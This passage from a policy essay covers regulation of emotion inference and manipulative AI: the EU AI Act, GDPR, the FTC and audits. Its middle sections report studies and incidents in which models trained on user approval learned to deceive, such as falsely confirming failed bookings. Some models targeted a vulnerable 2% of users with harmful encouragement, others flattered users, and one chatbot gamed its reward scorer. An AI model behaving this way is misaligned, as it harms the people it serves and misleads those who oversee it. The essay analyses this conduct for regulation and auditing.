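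Under these definitions, whether data about a gesture counts as neural data can depend on how it was collected. Meta sells glasses with a wristband that detects electrical activity in the muscles of the forearm. Readings from the band would probably count as neural data in California, but a camera recording of the same hand would not. An estimate of the wearer's concentration based on her gaze would not count either, even if it revealed more than the readings or the recording.

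People seem to care more about what companies infer than about which device collects the data. Bozkir and colleagues surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany, and found no sign that concern differed between augmented reality glasses and phones. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about identity or sexual preference than about alertness or stress, and more comfortable when the use benefited them. This is an argument for rules based on the inference and its purpose, although people's comfort is only a rough guide to harm. For example, detecting stress could do more harm than detecting identity if a lender used it to time an offer.

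### A system that names no emotion

A rule about inferences is harder to apply when no inference can be identified. For example, a shop's software might use gaze to choose between showing a discount and showing reviews. It outputs only predicted sales, so the company could say that it infers no emotion. A regulator could reply that a predicted purchase is an inferred intention. The Commission's draft guidelines support a broad reading, under which a company cannot avoid the rules by describing anger as an "angry attitude". But that principle covers renamed emotions, and the shop's software does not label emotions under any name.

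The software that learned to make offers at 1 a.m. falls outside the Act's emotion recognition rules on any reading, because it uses clock times and sales records, which are not biometric data. The Act separately bans some manipulative AI, whatever data it uses.

Data protection law applies to both systems if they use information linked to customers. Under the GDPR, a customer can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. If the 1 a.m. schedule turned out to single out depressed people, the 2023 ruling would also make it hard for the company to defend itself by saying it never meant to learn about their health. But someone would first have to discover the pattern, and the company has little reason to look for it.

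Legislators could close part of the gap by restricting the use of certain signals instead of the inferences drawn from them. For example, a law could forbid shops to use gaze, movement or typing rhythm to choose offers or prices unless the customer had asked for it. An inspector would only need to check whether the program received the data, without anyone having to decide whether its output was an emotion, an intention or neither. The rule would still not cover the 1 a.m. software. It would also restrict harmless uses, such as showing a price when a customer looks at a product, but shops could still offer these as a setting that customers switch on.

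### Accessibility and distress

Restrictions on collection don't have to stop disabled people from using their eyes as a controller. If a woman who can't move her hands selects a button by looking at it for a second, the headset can detect this and send the app only her choice. Some apps need more data, such as a therapy program that measures how her eyes follow a moving target. Giving only that program permission makes more sense than opening the eye tracker to every app.

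The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers a chatbot that detects panic in a caller's voice, but not one that detects suicidal planning from typed words. The text-based chatbot can therefore operate without the Act's high-risk safeguards, but so can a companion app that scans messages for loneliness to sell subscriptions. Under the GDPR, a record that someone may be suicidal is probably health data. A service meant to help should ask for consent in advance, because the exception for saving lives applies only when a person is incapable of consenting.

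At work, the ban also blocks well-meant systems that would offer support to stressed employees. Employees probably lose little, since the predictions for new people in Naegelin and colleagues' office study were close to useless. An employer could instead ask employees whether they are stressed, or offer help to everyone. A more accurate system would strengthen the case for an exception, but employees would still need a way to keep the results from their managers.

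A blind man may need the camera in his smart glasses in a café where other customers don't want to be filmed. Neither on-device processing nor consent fully resolves this conflict. *Smart glasses*, by Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, recognises the benefits for people with visual and hearing impairments, and a total ban would exclude some of the people who gain most from the glasses. A mode that described the room aloud and kept no images would meet much of the other customers' objection, but they couldn't tell whether he had switched it on.

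## Limits on training and adjusting AI for persuasion

Limits on collecting gaze or movement data do little to stop a chatbot from using what people type and which buttons they press to learn how to manipulate them. Regulators could instead restrict what companies reward the chatbot for in training, or how it may adapt to its users.

### How training on approval can produce manipulation

Developers refine a language model by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores may come from paid raters or from users who click a thumbs-up button. If hiding bad news earns more thumbs-ups than honesty does, training will make the model more likely to hide it, even if nobody asked for manipulation.

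Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model gave therapy to users tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage these behaviours. In another, it was a travel assistant whose booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

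The researchers then made only some of the therapy patients "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Some made-up numbers show why training would favour this. Suppose encouraging a drug habit raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 30% to 90% among the gameable 2%, but cuts it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would lower its average approval by about 67 percentage points. A model that encouraged only the gameable patients would raise it by

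0.02 × (90 − 30) = 1.2 percentage points

The second model scores best if it can tell the two groups apart. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the patients included hints that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The researchers report that the result held without these hints.

Two fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training made little difference to the therapist, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training helped more, but the travel assistant then stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also did not detect the problem, since the model trained with 2% gameable patients scored about the same as the original.

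Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers chose settings in which harmful replies would be rewarded. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of people, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens in real products.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

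OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the clicks may be only part of the cause.

OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

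A trial that measures approval can't detect a fault that raises it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over such problems even when the trial results look good. OpenAI caught the flattery within days, probably because it was so widespread. A model that flattered only 2% of users would have been much harder to catch.

### What researchers have found since

Real conversations show the same conflict between approval and users' interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users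 had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those flagged for moderate or severe risk.

This is only a correlation, and people looking for validation may simply be generous raters. Even so, a developer who rewarded thumbs-ups would reward these conversations more than most. Regret is also an unreliable check. Some users were sorry they had sent messages Claude wrote for them, but most of those who acted on false beliefs Claude had validated expressed no regret.

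Sycophancy is also widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that people trusted sycophantic models more. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), emotional context in a message makes models more sycophantic. A chatbot may therefore be most agreeable to people who are upset, even without a separate program to recognise emotion.

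Rewarding sales can also encourage deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. One trained version of Llama wrote sales pitches that won 56% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. A trained version of Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons on social media, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

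The paper's abstract gives these changes as relative increases of 14.0% and 188.6%, which sound larger because the starting rates were so low. It also pairs the 14.0% with a sales gain from a different version of Llama, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Deception did not always increase, since Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The persuasive gain also extended beyond the simulation, as real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

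### Commercial incentives

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in about two months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

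Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that interprets what a user wants over several messages and helps run the auction for ad space. Advertisers can send back records of who later bought something. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurances that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that guardrails help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. Another company could use the detector behind such a guardrail to seek out those conversations.

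OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Clicking on an advertisement opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent serves a seller's goal and can adapt to each reply, so it has most of what Rosenberg's control loop requires, with typed words in place of sensors. However, the user chooses to start the conversation.

Other companies use AI conversations to target advertisements shown elsewhere. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements and posts in most countries. Meta says it excludes sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics.

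Meta also trains chatbots to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long trials, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the largest increase in active users' engagement was 19.4%. The characters also became much better at following instructions, so people may have stayed because they enjoyed a better product, but engagement would also rise if lonely people found it harder to stop.

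*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible loop in which agreeable replies bring a user back, she reveals more about herself, and the system exploits what she has revealed. The paper notes that existing studies do not establish the complete loop.

Personal agents that can buy things create a different conflict of interest. If a man asks his agent to order running shoes, it can pick a pair from a seller that pays the agent's developer a commission. The agent doesn't have to persuade him, because he has left the choice to it.

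### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act bans two kinds of manipulative AI. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
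3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a betting site offers a bonus to a customer who is chasing his losses, and he then loses his rent money. If he would otherwise have stopped, the third element is met, and the fourth probably is too. The first two are harder to establish. A bonus is an open offer, and according to the Act's preamble, common, lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. A regulator would have to argue that the hidden reason for the bonus's timing made it manipulative.

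The bans can cover a system that discovers manipulation by itself, as Williams and colleagues' model did, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including by gaming human feedback. The AI Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

The third element is difficult to prove for one person, since nobody can observe what he would have done without the bonus. A randomised trial can show that a bonus made more customers keep betting, but not which ones. The best evidence may therefore be in the company's own test results.

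The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it does not require a hidden or deceptive technique, so it applies more easily to the betting bonus. The Commission accepts that serious debt can count as an economic situation. Less clearly, gambling disorder might count as a disability. Loneliness does not qualify, in the Commission's view, because anyone can experience it, so a companion app that sells subscriptions to lonely users would have to meet the conditions of the first ban to be prohibited. Being tired and upset at three in the morning does not fit any of the three categories either.

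The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. The threshold of significant harm protects ordinary selling, but it may also protect manipulation that does a little harm to many people. If a shop's software manipulated a million customers into overpaying by £3 each, they would lose £3 million in total, but it is unclear whether any of them would have suffered significant harm.

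### Profiling limits, consumer law and company rules

The EU's Digital Services Act limits targeted advertising whether or not it causes harm. Online platforms may not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. They also may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be children. The largest platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public. This definition covers Instagram, but not a shop that sells only its own goods, and a chatbot that talks with users privately fits it poorly.

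The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so companies have no duties under it yet.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. These powers can be effective against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. A company that makes a companion app could argue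 that users can avoid harm by closing the app, but that argument is weaker if the app has learned which replies to a goodbye make people stay.

Developers also set their own rules, but these depend on enforcement. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids using the model to deceive people, but anyone can download the model and run it where Meta can't see what they do.

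### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could go further in at least four ways. They could ban live feedback loops that optimise persuasion, bar companies from using certain signals to sell things, bar certain objectives, or require companies to act in the user's interest. The table applies each rule to the five test cases from the earlier discussion of manipulation.

| Case | Live loops | Signals (gaze, voice, movement, typing rhythm) | Objectives (spending, time, approval) | User's interest |
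|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor simplifies a lesson | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shop shows a price when gaze settles | Caught if it keeps adjusting | Caught | Caught if tuned for sales | Allowed |
| Companion app sells to a lonely user | Caught if it keeps adjusting | Caught only if it uses these signals | Caught if tuned for sales | Probably caught |
| Betting site rewards loss chasing | Caught if it keeps adjusting | Allowed | Caught if tuned for deposits | Caught |
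| Software learns profitable timing | Allowed if it learns over weeks | Allowed | Caught | Caught if it exploits distress |

Rosenberg proposes the ban on live loops and would also stop companies from keeping the behavioural data that their devices collect. The ban would not depend on emotion labels or proof of harm. But every chatbot that answers an objection is adjusting to a person's reaction, so the ban, read literally, would forbid a health coach to change tactics when a smoker gets discouraged. It might also cover a recommendation feed that chooses each video based on the viewer's reaction to the last. Most A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, would be allowed because the product does not adjust during a session. A company could exploit the same gap by retraining its system overnight, so that the system stays fixed during the day but has already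 learned what to say to someone who frowns.

The ban raised earlier, on using signals such as gaze or heart rate to sell things, would be the easiest rule to check. It would still allow most A/B tests and click-based recommendations, and a health coach could use heart rate as long as it did not sell anything. However, the only case the ban is certain to cover is the price display, which is fairly harmless. Companies could also switch to substitutes, such as tracking how long a customer spends on a page instead of where she looks.

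A ban on certain objectives is the only one of the four that reliably covers software that learns profitable timing. If the ban applied to every business, it would also outlaw many ordinary A/B tests, most commercial recommendation systems and any health-coaching app tuned to keep people exercising with it. A narrower rule could forbid betting companies from optimising bonuses to increase deposits, or companion apps from optimising for how long people stay after saying goodbye.

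Companies could evade a law that barred only the direct use of engagement data as a reward, because they can train a chatbot to be engaging without writing that objective into the training code. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbots mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. They then ran trials on users to measure whether each version increased engagement. Such a law would not cover most of this process.

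Of the four rules, a duty to act in the user's interest best matches the moral differences between the cases. It is also the only one that clearly covers the agent that chooses shoes to earn a commission. It would allow helpful coaching and recommendations, as well as A/B tests of honest designs. But it would be too demanding for an ordinary shop, which nobody expects to recommend a rival's cheaper jacket. It makes more sense for personal agents and for chatbots that give personal advice, since people rely on their judgment as they would on a financial adviser's.

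The obvious way to evade a duty to act in the user's interest is to define that interest as satisfaction. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for well-being, because rewarding short-term approval predictably leads to sycophancy. Measuring well-being by asking people how they feel straight after a conversation would still reward short-term approval. Asking them a month later would be slower, but the measure would be harder to game.

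The best combination would probably be a duty on agents and advisers, narrow limits on objectives in gambling and companion apps, and a ban on using bodily signals to sell things. A general ban on live loops would add little to these, and courts would struggle to distinguish manipulative loops from ordinary conversation.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who could test only the finished product might miss targeted manipulation, as standard tests did with Williams and colleagues' model. The researchers point out that a reliable check needs the kinds of conversations used in training, which usually only the developer has.

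1. **Objectives:** what the company rewarded, how much weight it gave each reward, and which results decided whether a version was released. The GPT-4o update went wrong partly because a new reward weakened an old one.
2. **Inputs:** every signal that reaches the system, including its memory of past conversations and the purchase records that advertisers send back.
3. **Reward records:** which replies scored well and what happened afterwards. In one of Nie and colleagues' versions, the scoring model preferred the new chatbot's replies in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to please the scorer. An auditor could look for the same mismatch between high scores and later refunds or complaints.
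4. **Results by subgroup:** who accounts for the improvement. In the made-up therapy example, the whole 1.2-point rise in approval came from 2% of users.

A company without a label for vulnerability can still break down its results by spending, hours of use, time of day and cancelled orders. If 2% of users were gameable and everyone talked equally often, a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with gameable users, so an auditor would do better to start with the replies that earned unusually high rewards from the heaviest users.

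The auditor also has to examine the company that controls where advertisements appear. OpenAI says its own system controls all decisions about where ChatGPT advertisements appear, so an advertiser might not know why a particular person saw one.

Such audits need not expose everyone's conversations. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that groups conversations and describes each group without showing the raw text. Its summaries were sometimes inaccurate, so an auditor would still need permission to check some of the original conversations.

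### Showing people the tactics

Software can also warn people about manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could click to see the relevant words and an explanation.

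People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The comparison group saw no warning, so the general notice may account for much of the reduction. A third group that saw only the notice would show how much the labels added.

Detecting the tactics is harder. Before each reply in the experiment, the chatbot had to record which tactic it planned to use, and the researchers took their labels from that record. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's answers matched theirs little better than chance. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to share such records voluntarily. A regulator could require it to, but a system that learned to manipulate people from their thumbs-up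 ratings might never have recorded a plan.
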